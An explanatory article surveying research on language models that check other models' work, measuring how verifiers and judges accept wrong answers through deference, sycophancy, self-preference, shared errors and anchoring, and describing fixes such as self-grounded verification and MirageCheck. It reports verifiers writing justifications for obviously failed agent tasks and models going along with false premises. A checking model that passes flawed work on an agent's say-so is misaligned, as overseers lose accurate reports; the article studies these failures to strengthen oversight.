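# How deference between AI models weakens the use of AI to check AI

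## How one model checks another, and how deference is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text, code or worked solutions in reply to a request. These models produce work far faster than people can check it, so developers and companies increasingly use a second model to pass or fail the answer, list its faults or score it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review, content moderation and compliance review among the jobs already done this way. The check fails when the second model accepts an answer because someone proposed it, stated it confidently or claimed to have verified it, rather than because it is right. This is deference, a shift toward another party's stated answer or verdict that the evidence does not justify. Measuring deference takes care because a checking model can also accept wrong answers for other reasons.

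### The roles

The model whose answer is under review is the *solver*. What it hands over, with any reasoning attached, is the *candidate answer*.

A *critic* writes out what is wrong with an answer, with or without a verdict. In code review, the solver proposes a change to a program and the critic comments on the lines that look faulty. Critics can also assist human reviewers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who read model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they found unaided.

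A *verifier* decides whether a given answer is right or wrong. Developers mostly use verifiers as filters. The solver writes many answers to one problem, and the verifier discards those it classifies as wrong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each solver write 64 answers per problem and kept only those the verifier accepted.

A *judge* is a model that scores or compares answers. Judges grade benchmarks when no answer key exists or the work is too long to mark by hand. They also often decide whether AI agents have succeeded at long tasks involving files, databases and code. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the records of this work have become too numerous and complex for people to grade. In training, judges can supply the reward, so that a high score strengthens the behaviour that earned it. They can also choose the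 training examples, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes pipelines that keep an example only when enough judges agree on it.

### Why checking might be easier than solving

Using one model to check another relies on the hope that checking takes less skill or effort than solving. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a long time but checking a finished one takes moments. It also lists tasks without this advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. The use of critics relies on a related idea, which Recchia and colleagues describe for debates between models. One flaw is enough to refute a wrong claim, so finding it may be easier than confirming that a correct claim has none.

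The evidence on whether language models are better at checking answers than at producing them is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models mark their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, with human annotators as the standard. The share of steps that a model marked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. Exceeding the second share is easier than it sounds, because a model that approved every one of its own steps would match it. For questions of fact, *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work that found models no better at checking than at answering on one standard question set, but it disputes that this holds for all factual tasks. It also notes that many methods for having models correct themselves simply assume that checking is easier.

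Even where checking is easier, it helps only if the checker's errors differ from the solver's. A verifier that solves each problem afresh and compares answers catches the solver's mistakes unless it makes the same ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. Using a verifier to filter answers helped least when a model checked its own and most when the verifier came from a different model family, and the benefit shrank as the two models' answers grew more alike. Such differences may become harder to find as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

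### Two error rates and a worked example

A checking model can go wrong in two ways. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. (Papers on verifiers often treat acceptance as the "positive" outcome, so the "false positive rate" in Lu and colleagues is the false acceptance rate.)

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. The checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

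| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

This checker helps a little as a filter. Of the 875 answers it accepts, 76% are right, compared with 70% before filtering. Lu and colleagues call this six-point difference the *verifier gain*. As a grader, the checker is badly misleading, because it puts the solver's accuracy at 87.5% when the true figure is 70%, and nobody can correct the estimate without knowing both error rates. The checker's own accuracy does little to reveal the problem. Its verdicts are right on 755 of the 1,000 answers, which looks respectable, but accepting every answer would be right on 700.

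### Sensitivity and criterion

The checker in the example lets through 70% of wrong answers either because it cannot detect the errors or because it requires a lot of evidence before it rejects an answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sounds and images, separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model. Applied to the checker, the model assigns each answer an internal value for how wrong it appears, and the checker rejects the answer when that value passes a cut-off. Wrong answers appear more wrong on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap.

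The "signal" to detect is a wrong answer. A *hit* is therefore the rejection of a wrong answer, and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a right one. Write H for the hit rate, which is one minus the false acceptance rate, and F for the false-alarm rate, which equals the false rejection rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, below which a share p of the area lies. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.05) = −1.64 and z(0.30) = −0.52.

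*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average wrong answer and the average right answer as they appear to the checker. When d′ is zero, the checker cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the checker's cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A higher c means a more lenient checker, with positive values indicating a lean toward accepting answers and negative values a lean toward rejecting them.

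In the example, H = 0.30 and F = 0.05, so d′ = −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1, and c = −½(−0.52 − 1.64), also about 1.1. The checker has some ability to tell right from wrong and a strong lean toward acceptance. If its sensitivity stayed the same and its criterion moved to zero, it would reject about 71% of wrong answers and 29% of right ones, or about 200 right answers. Of the answers it accepted, 85% would be right, up from 76%, but the share of correct verdicts would fall from 75.5% to about 71%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the checker is for. A developer who can cheaply sample more answers would probably prefer the new criterion. Someone using the checker to grade a benchmark would understate the solver's accuracy, at about 58%.

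The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. This usually happens because their criterion changes, and the remedies that came from that diagnosis would not work if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Similarly, a checking model with low d′ needs more skill or better evidence, but one with a high c may need only a stricter threshold. Chen and colleagues applied these measures to models that audit other models and found that detailed accounts of checking changed c but left d′ roughly the same.

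The measure d′ is independent of strictness only if the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Researchers can test that assumption with graded ratings but not with accept-or-reject verdicts. With verdicts alone, a small change in d′ alongside a large change in c is therefore weak evidence that the checker's ability has changed. When a checker catches every wrong answer, z(H) is infinite. To avoid this, researchers commonly add half a case to the counts of hits and false alarms and one case to each total, so values near the ceiling depend partly on this adjustment.

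### Isolating deference

None of these numbers identifies a cause. A high c describes *over-acceptance*, a pattern of verdicts in which a model accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones, but does not explain it. To show deference, an experimenter holds the candidate answer and the evidence fixed, changes only what someone asserts about them, and checks whether the verdict moves toward the assertion.

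In a study by Brown and colleagues, judges graded the recorded work of AI agents and could use tools to inspect the results themselves. Each judge graded an item three times, and the majority grade counted as its verdict. It then graded the same item three more times with one added sentence stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The main measure counts only reversals on items that the judge had graded correctly without that sentence, so inability to reach the right verdict is a poor explanation for the reversals.

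When a judge has nothing else to go on, an expert's contrary finding is a fair reason for it to become less sure, so an experimenter would need to say how reliable such notes usually are before calling any change unjustified. That reason is weaker when the judge can examine the finished work directly and has already reached the right verdict by doing so. A more practical worry is that verdicts can also reverse by chance. The majority of three runs can change on a close case even without the added sentence, so a second round without it gives a baseline for the rate of reversals. The measure also excludes every item the judge got wrong at first, and these may include the ones on which it was least certain and most open to suggestion.

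### Other causes of over-acceptance

The simplest alternative is *inability*, meaning that the checker cannot find the error, whoever vouches for the answer. Removing the assertion then changes nothing, and d′ is low with or without it. Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve problems better generally also verify them better, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. They also found that the hit rate drops substantially as the solver gets stronger, because stronger solvers make errors that are harder to spot. But inability alone does not produce acceptance. A checker that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones might reject them all, so over-acceptance also requires a lenient criterion, which needs its own explanation.

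A *shared error* is a mistake that the solver and the checking model would each make independently. An evaluator can detect one by giving the checking model the problem in a fresh session, without the candidate answer. If it reaches the same wrong answer, the shared error is enough to explain why it approved the solver's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. Counting only these questions keeps two accurate models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would still agree a third of the time.

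*Self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others, is harder to isolate. Lu and colleagues found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own family, while its false acceptance rate for other families fell slightly. Self-preference would produce that pattern, but so would shared error, since models in the same family tend to make the same mistakes. To separate the two, a test needs wrong answers that match in quality and differ only in authorship, on problems the checking model solves correctly when working alone. If the model still accepts its own wrong answers more often than those of an unrelated model, shared error is unlikely to be the reason.

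### Sycophancy

Researchers had identified a related failure before they studied models that check other models. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, define *sycophancy* as a model's tendency to agree with a user's position even when that position is factually wrong. They attribute it partly to preference-based training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. If people favour answers that agree with them, training strengthens the model's tendency to agree.

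Deference between models may come from a habit of agreeing with users. A candidate answer often reaches the checking model inside a user's message, and the habit could extend to whatever the message contains. This is still a hypothesis. Kasprova and colleagues distinguish agreement with a user from conformity to other models, and they cite work in which the various forms of sycophancy correlate only weakly with one another. If the hypothesis is right, the models that defer most readily to users should also shift most when shown another model's verdict, and training that reduces deference to users should also reduce deference to other models.

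## How often checking models accept wrong answers

Verifiers usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones, but how much more often depends on the task, the solver and the verifier. Measured false acceptance rates range from 11% to 83%.

### Judging the work of AI agents

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, measured both error rates for models that judge AI agents operating a computer by clicking and typing. The agents succeeded on 47% of 910 tasks on simulated websites and 22% of 369 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Each judging model read the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, then labelled the attempt a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as acceptance. Most of the models judged both sets of tasks, nearly 1,300 attempts in total.

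The correct verdicts came from scripts that inspect the state of the website or computer. Some of these scripts had errors, so the researchers repaired the web-task scripts. The repaired scripts matched human labels on 98% of a separate set of attempts.

| Verifier | Web: failures accepted | Web: successes rejected | Desktop: failures accepted | Desktop: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
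| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 74% | 9% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69% | 6% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 15% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 10% | 37% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 12% | 24% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 11% | 17% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 17% | 14% | 10% |

Every verifier in the table accepted failures at a higher rate than it rejected successes, although for o4-mini and GPT-5 the two rates are only four points apart on the desktop tasks. The effect of these errors also depends on how often the agent fails. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 37% of the desktop failures, and because failures were so common, the agent's success rate would be 50% going by its verdicts, when it was actually 22%.

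By a rough calculation from the web results, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 have similar sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.1 and 1.2. The criterion falls from 1.0 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.6 for GPT-4.1, so most of the larger model's advantage in catching failures comes from being stricter. GPT-5 is both more sensitive and stricter, with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0.2.

Andrade and colleagues also used a verifier to supervise a robot arm on a two-part task. With an ordinary verifier, the share of attempts that completed both parts fell from 24% to 16%. Each condition had 50 attempts, so this was a drop from 12 successes to 8, which could easily be due to chance.

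The leniency on screen tasks persisted through most changes to the procedure. Ratings stayed bunched at the favourable end across 28 prompt templates that varied the rating scale, the order of the criteria and the wording. When the prompt asked for a score from 1 to 10, 74% of the scores fell in the top tenth of the scale, although fewer than half the attempts had succeeded. Removing the "partial success" option raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's false acceptance rate on the web tasks from 53% to 64%, while its false rejection rate stayed at 10%, so it apparently passed some of the attempts that it had previously labelled partial successes.

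Repeated judging did not help either. Over 7,280 verdicts on the web tasks, eight per attempt, the model judged failed attempts correctly only 48% of the time. A majority vote picks the most common verdict for each item, so it cannot correct a bias that most of the verdicts share. Extended reasoning before the verdict cut the false acceptance rate from 53% to 45% on web tasks and from 37% to 27% on desktop tasks. Having the verifier describe how such tasks are normally done before it saw the attempt reduced the rate more.

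Some of the accepted failures were obvious. An agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind searched for the product, put the first result in the basket and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The verifier wrote a justification for calling this a success. In another case, the agent gave an answer that nothing in the record supported, and the verifier accepted it.

### Checking compared with solving

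*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares how accurately models solve tasks with how accurately they verify answers to the same tasks. Models were often less accurate at verifying than at solving, across multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

When a question has a single correct final answer, a model should be at least as accurate at verifying answers as it is at solving the same problems. It could solve the problem itself and accept the candidate answer only if the two answers match, so its verdict would be correct whenever its own solution was. A model that does worse than this is failing to use an ability it has. The argument does not extend to writing programs, because two correct programs can look quite different and a verifier cannot simply compare them.

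*Hard2Verify*, by contrast, found that models marked steps more accurately than they wrote them. The two results may both be correct, because *Hard2Verify* used difficult mathematics, where models make more mistakes when solving problems.

The workshop paper describes two weaknesses behind the gap. Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and they missed small, local errors in nearly correct solutions. Giving the model an explicit rubric (a list of criteria to apply) improved its accuracy.

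A rubric can raise a verifier's accuracy by making it stricter, without making it much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Andrade and colleagues compared a prompt containing criteria written for the web tasks with a plain success-or-failure prompt. With the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash's false acceptance rate fell from 64% to 47%, but its false rejection rate rose from 10% to 17%. Its ability to tell right from wrong (d′) barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.0, while its bias toward accepting answers (the criterion) halved, from 0.8 to 0.4. The two prompts differed in more than the rubric, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

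Lu and colleagues found that filtering answers with a verifier helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on questions that require factual recall. A verifier can redo a calculation, but if it has not learned a fact, it usually cannot derive that fact from the answer it is checking.

### Problem difficulty and solver strength

Zhou and colleagues varied these factors one at a time on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. GPT-4o and 14 open models with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters each served as both solver and verifier. Every verifier judged eight answers per problem from each solver, half of them correct where possible, so each verifier gave roughly half a million verdicts. A problem counted as hard if the solvers rarely answered it correctly.

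As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more right answers, but their false acceptance rate showed no consistent trend. The researchers traced the increase in false rejections to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On hard problems, a verifier's own solution is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects a right answer that doesn't match. In the hard group, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained this kind of mistake. For two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, the false acceptance rate also fell as problems got easier.

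On the hardest questions about text, the verifiers did worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to verifiers relying on their own wrong solutions. For example, suppose a question has three options, and the verifier picks one of the two wrong ones and accepts only answers that match it. It rejects every right answer and, if the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, accepts half of the wrong ones. The verifier makes these errors without any general tendency to approve answers.

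Solver strength, by contrast, mostly affected the false acceptance rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. The comparison was limited to problems that every solver had answered wrongly at least once, because strong solvers' wrong answers would otherwise come only from hard problems. Acceptance of right answers rose only slightly with solver strength, since it was already high.

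The agent experiments show a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 37% of failures by an agent built on GPT-4o and 53% of failures by a stronger agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. Being from the same model family does not seem to explain the increase, because the rate was also 37% for an agent built on the older Gemini 2.0.

In these results the verifier separated successes from failures about equally well for both agents (d′ was 1.2 for the GPT-4o agent), but its criterion was much more lenient for the stronger agent, at 0.7 against 0.3. The verifier may still have applied the same standard to both. If all of a strong agent's work looks more competent, including its failures, the midpoint from which the criterion is measured shifts, and a verifier with a fixed standard passes more of both the successes and the failures.

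### Why a strong solver's mistakes are harder to catch

A weak solver's wrong answer often contains a fault that a reader can spot without solving the problem. It may contradict itself, get a simple sum wrong or stop before reaching a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for these three faults in 98,782 wrong answers and found them less often as solvers got stronger. In the strong solvers' wrong answers that they examined individually, a typical mistake came early, such as overlooking a case that the problem requires, and the rest of the solution followed correctly from it. Checking each line against the one before doesn't reveal such a mistake, so the verifier catches it only if it checks for what the solution has left out.

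The count may be unreliable because a model, GPT-4.1 mini, did the classifying. If verifiers miss contradictions in polished writing, GPT-4.1 mini may have missed them too, and the measured decline could be steeper than the real one. Still, the explanation fits the finding in *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* that models miss local errors in nearly correct solutions, which are otherwise as coherent as correct ones.

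It also fits what Andrade and colleagues found about the length of an agent's attempt. Averaged over three verifiers, the false acceptance rate on desktop tasks was 59% for attempts of up to 10 steps and 11% for those longer than 30, even though long records might seem harder to judge. The failures that verifiers accepted tended to be short and tidy. Only 2% of the longest attempts succeeded, and many of the failures among them were obvious, with agents opening irrelevant applications or deleting files.

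The baseline verifier that accepted about half of the failed web attempts was still competitive with the best existing judges on AgentRewardBench, a public test of models that evaluate agents. Andrade and colleagues attribute the good score partly to the test's material, which includes weak agents stuck in loops and pages that failed to load. A published score based on failures like these will make a verifier look more dependable than it will be on a capable agent's work.

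### What a stronger verifier adds

The link Zhou and colleagues found between solving and verifying ability was weaker on very hard and very easy problems. On hard mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both verified answers with around 70% accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B could both solve almost everything, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten percentage points. Being able to solve a problem was evidently not enough to spot another model's mistake on it.

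A stronger verifier also added little when the solver was strong. As solvers improved, the verifiers GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B both caught fewer errors, and the difference between them narrowed. On reasoning about text, both missed more than half of the strongest solver's wrong answers, and GPT-4o missed more than Qwen2.5-7B.

Weak solvers benefited more from checking. On one group of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 outscored the 9-billion-parameter version by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

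### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

Error rates based on verdicts alone can make a checking model look more accurate than it is. If the model rejects a wrong answer because of an imaginary flaw and misses the real one, its verdict is still scored as correct. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to expose such cases. It consists of five sets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Experts either confirmed each answer as correct or identified its specific errors, so researchers can check whether a model found the real flaw.

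Some of the flawed answers came from a search for examples that models found difficult. Others came from a model told to insert a mistake, and experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote them. This selection makes the collection useful for comparing critics, but a critic's miss rate on it does not estimate how often the critic would miss an ordinary solver's errors.

Frontier models of early 2025 varied widely in how well they critiqued these answers, and the experts outperformed the best model on some of the tasks. A knowledgeable person could therefore do those tasks, so missing information or faulty questions cannot explain the models' failures on them.

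### Accepting a false premise

*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* presents two kinds of tests. In the first, a model grades solutions to mathematics problems that include both images and text. In the second, the model receives a problem with contradictory conditions and should point out the contradiction instead of producing an answer.

The paper's prominent figures come from the contradictory problems. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, behaved sycophantically on 36% of these problems, and on 70% after the researchers excluded samples where the model was not competent enough. If none of the excluded samples counted as sycophantic, the 70% figure is based on about half of the problems. Neither figure is a false acceptance rate, because the model had no candidate answer to check.

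*BrokenMath* (2025) raises another objection to earlier tests that use contradictory problems. Such problems are ambiguous, and a model that answers one may have assumed a misprint and solved the version that made sense. *BrokenMath* instead uses 504 well-formed but false theorems adapted from competition problems. GPT-5 produced "proofs" for 29% of them, according to the announcement by INSAIT, the research institute that released the test. The test still measures solving rather than checking, but it shows that strong models often go along with a false statement in the task. That makes it plausible that they would do the same with a false statement in a candidate answer.

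*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* also reports that training on human preferences increased the sycophantic behaviour. This is evidence for the suspected link between preference training and sycophancy, but not evidence that the link extends to models that check other models.

### How far the rates apply to newer models

Developers have since released stronger models than almost all of those tested here. Zhou and colleagues got their results mainly from GPT-4o and open models of at most 72 billion parameters, although they confirmed the effects of difficulty and solver strength on the larger Qwen3-235B. The newest verifier in the agent experiments is GPT-5, and the figures for GPT-5.2 concern contradictory problems.

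The false acceptance rate is hard to extrapolate because better verifiers lower it and better solvers raise it. In the experiments by Andrade and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 accepted 58% of the GPT-4o agent's failures. Replacing the verifier with Gemini 2.5 Flash cut the rate to 37%, but it rose to 53% when the agent was also built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a single comparison on one set of tasks, but it suggests that a developer who upgrades solver and verifier together should measure the rate again before assuming it has improved.

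### Why leniency alone does not establish deference

A verifier can accept most wrong answers without deferring to anyone. Suppose that a solver is right 90% of the time and that the verifier has a d′ of 1.5, about the same as GPT-5 on the web tasks. If the verifier aims only to maximize correct verdicts, it should reject an answer only when the evidence of error outweighs the nine-to-one odds that the answer is right. Under the bell-curve model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of those odds divided by d′, or about 1.5. The verifier would then accept 76% of wrong answers and reject about 1% of right ones, an extreme over-acceptance that results entirely from the solver's record.

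That reasoning cannot justify the leniency on the desktop tasks, where 78% of the attempts failed and a verifier should have leaned toward rejection to get the most verdicts right. But the verifiers did not have the agent's success rate. Assuming that agents usually succeed would have led to much the same verdicts as trusting this agent because it had declared its task finished.

Andrade and colleagues found that over-acceptance persisted when the verifier and agent came from different model families. The verifiers saw screenshots and actions without any text taken directly from the agent, so a preference for their own writing is an unlikely cause. The study compared models and scoring prompts but did not vary whether anyone vouched for the work. A verifier that approves a purchase the agent never completed may have relied on the agent's decision to stop, or it may have failed to notice that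 the checkout was missing, and both produce the same false acceptance.

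## How seeing a proposed answer biases the model that checks it

A verifier that approves work because the agent treated it as finished may be showing *anchoring*, in which seeing a candidate answer or an earlier score skews the checker's judgement. The term comes from research on people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic experiment by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

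A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text that came before. Anchoring on a candidate answer would therefore work like this:

1. The prompt contains the candidate, so the candidate can influence the reply from the first word.
2. The model's reasoning starts from the candidate. It goes over what the solver did instead of working out what a right answer needs.
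3. The model looks for reasons why the candidate could be right and usually finds some, because most wrong answers are partly right. It doesn't look for what is missing.
4. The verdict follows from the reasons the model has already written.

If this account is right, the bias should disappear when the model works out what a right answer needs before it sees the proposed answer. An anchored model should also tend to accept two incompatible answers to the same question when an experimenter proposes them one at a time.

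### Describing success before seeing the attempt

Andrade and colleagues built a checking procedure around the first prediction. In *self-grounded verification*, the model first receives the task and the opening screenshot, without the agent's actions, and describes how such a task is normally done. It then receives its own description together with the full record and gives a verdict. Write q for the task, s for the opening screenshot, τ for the full record and C for the instructions. The model draws a description k and then a verdict r:

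k ~ P(k | q, s, C)

r ~ P(r | q, τ, C, k)

The first line doesn't include the record τ, so the agent's actions can't affect the description. For an agent told to buy the cheapest product of some kind, the description might mention sorting by price and completing the checkout, which gives the verifier specific steps to look for.

The procedure reduced false acceptance in all 14 model configurations tested on web and desktop tasks. The false acceptance rate fell most for GPT-4.1 mini, from 60% to 35%. GPT-5's fell from 22% to 13%. Overall accuracy rose by 4 to 14 percentage points.

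Part of the improvement came from greater strictness. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks, false acceptance fell from 53% to 29% while false rejection rose from 10% to 16%, so d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.5 and the criterion fell from about 0.7 to 0.2. On the desktop tasks, d′ hardly changed (2.2 to 2.3), while the criterion fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Some of the extra rejections are debatable. The scripts that defined success would pass an agent that bought the first search result if it happened to be the cheapest, but the verifier now rejected that agent for never comparing prices.

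The improvement carried over to agents working under supervision. A web agent completed 45% of its tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with a self-grounded one. For the desktop agent, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%. The robot arm's success rate rose from 24% to 32%, which is only four more successes in 50 attempts.

Performance got worse when the models wrote the description of success in a single step, with the attempt already in view, and Andrade and colleagues report that the models tended to fit their descriptions to the attempt. This supports anchoring as the reason. But the description is also a checklist, which could help even a verifier that was never anchored by reminding it to look for the checkout it had overlooked for some other reason.

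### Wrong answers that survive when the candidate is hidden

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the first prediction more directly on six open vision-language models (models that read images as well as text), each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used five sets of questions about medical images. A typical question asks what a scan shows or which side of the body a finding is on. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh session, judged whether its own answers were correct.

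On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, ranging from 46% for Phi-4 to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The false acceptance rate exceeded the false rejection rate in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. Medical images seem to be unusually hard, since a smaller comparison found false acceptance 22 to 34 percentage points higher on them than on everyday images.

The researchers then had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers that any of them had written, without saying which model wrote each one, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. A statistical model adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. If a verifier accepts half of the comparable wrong answers from other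 models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers, as they would if they generally preferred their own writing, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger for their wrong answers. This difference ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma 4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4, though most of the estimates for individual models were too imprecise to interpret.

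Anchoring on a visible candidate does not explain why authorship matters, since every verifier saw a candidate in every case. Jin and colleagues' next experiment explains more. For a sample of about 1,500 wrong answers, they had the model that wrote each one answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. The new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases, and was right in only 8.3%.

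Removing the proposed answer eliminated very few of the errors, because these models misread the image in much the same way each time. Re-solving the question and comparing the results worked even worse than ordinary verification, accepting about 90% of wrong answers on average.

The test shows that anchoring is not needed to explain most of these acceptances. Each model was re-solving questions it had already got wrong, so it was likely to repeat many of its wrong answers. The test does not refute anchoring, and it does not measure how much seeing a proposed answer increases acceptance when the model has no settled answer of its own.

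A smaller experiment in the same study provides evidence on that and on the second prediction. The researchers took 255 questions on which Phi-4 had produced two different answers and proposed each answer to it separately. Phi-4 accepted both answers for 73% of the questions. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both for 63 of 68 questions. A fixed misreading of the image cannot produce that pattern, because it would favour the same answer both times. The experiment covers only one model and questions on which its answer had already changed between attempts, so anchoring may matter mainly when the checker is unsure.

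Jin and colleagues also tested whether the verifiers were ignoring the image. When they replaced each image with the most similar one available, the verifiers still accepted about 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. The image did affect the verdicts, but changing it removed wrong acceptances only slightly more often than right ones. Marking the relevant region of the image did not reliably help either.

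### Contrast, Measure and Bind

If hiding the candidate leaves the model to repeat its own mistake, a better check has to ask the model something other than the original question. Jin and colleagues' procedure, MirageCheck, does this for every answer that the verifier initially accepts. The same model carries out each step in a fresh session. It begins by answering the question without seeing the candidate, which supplies a rival answer. Three steps follow:

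- **Contrast.** The model sees the candidate and the rival but not the image. It writes a neutral question about what in the image would tell the two apart.
- **Measure.** The model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the record is then fixed.
- **Bind.** The model sees the record and both answers, in random order and without labels. It picks the answer that the record supports, and the acceptance stands only if that answer is the candidate.

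Suppose a chest X-ray shows a white patch in the patient's right lung. These images usually show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right lung appears on the left side of the picture. When asked which lung is affected, the model confuses the side of the picture with the side of the patient and answers "the left lung". The ordinary verifier accepts this answer.

On a fresh attempt, the model answers "the right lung", which becomes the rival answer. In the Contrast step, it compares the two answers and writes the question, "On which side of the picture is the white patch, and on which side is the letter L that marks the patient's left?" In the Measure step, it looks at the X-ray and records that the patch is on the left of the picture and the L is on the right. In the Bind step, it reads this record beside the two unlabelled answers. The patch is on the opposite side from the L, so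 the record supports "the right lung", and the procedure withdraws its acceptance of the other answer.

The rival answer only identifies what needs checking and doesn't count as a vote, so it would have been just as useful if it had been wrong. But the check requires a rival that differs from the candidate, and the re-solving experiment suggests that a fresh attempt often doesn't produce one. A mistake in the Measure step, such as misreading the marker, would also lead to the wrong conclusion.

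Averaged over the six models, the procedure lowered the false acceptance rate from 71% to 45%. Self-grounded verification, which the researchers adapted to the same questions, lowered it to 59%. (Another set of averages in the paper gives 40% for the new procedure and the same 59% for self-grounded verification, so the advantage is either 15 or 19 points.) The new procedure also raised the false rejection rate from about 19% to 36%. By a rough calculation from these averages, the verifiers became much stricter (the criterion fell from 0.7 to 0.1) but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ rose from 0.3 to 0.5).

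To show that strictness could not explain the benefit, Jin and colleagues withdrew a matching number of acceptances at random on one question set. This lowered *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, from 56.4% to 55.3%. The full procedure raised it to 64.2%. But random withdrawal is a weak comparison, because a stricter verifier would withdraw its least convincing acceptances first. Under the bell-curve model, moving the ordinary verifier's criterion to zero would have raised its balanced accuracy to about 59%. The full procedure's 64.2% is still higher, so on this question set it did improve the verifier's ability to find errors.

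Other comparisons suggest that the improvement comes from the targeted question. Without the Contrast step, the false acceptance rate on a subset of pathology questions rose from 53% to 72%. The full procedure needs about nine model calls per answer, but a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts performed worse, with a false acceptance rate of 76% compared with 56% for the full procedure on the cases compared. Letting the model see the two competing answers during the Measure step raised false acceptance by 3 points, a small but direct effect of having an answer in view while looking for evidence.

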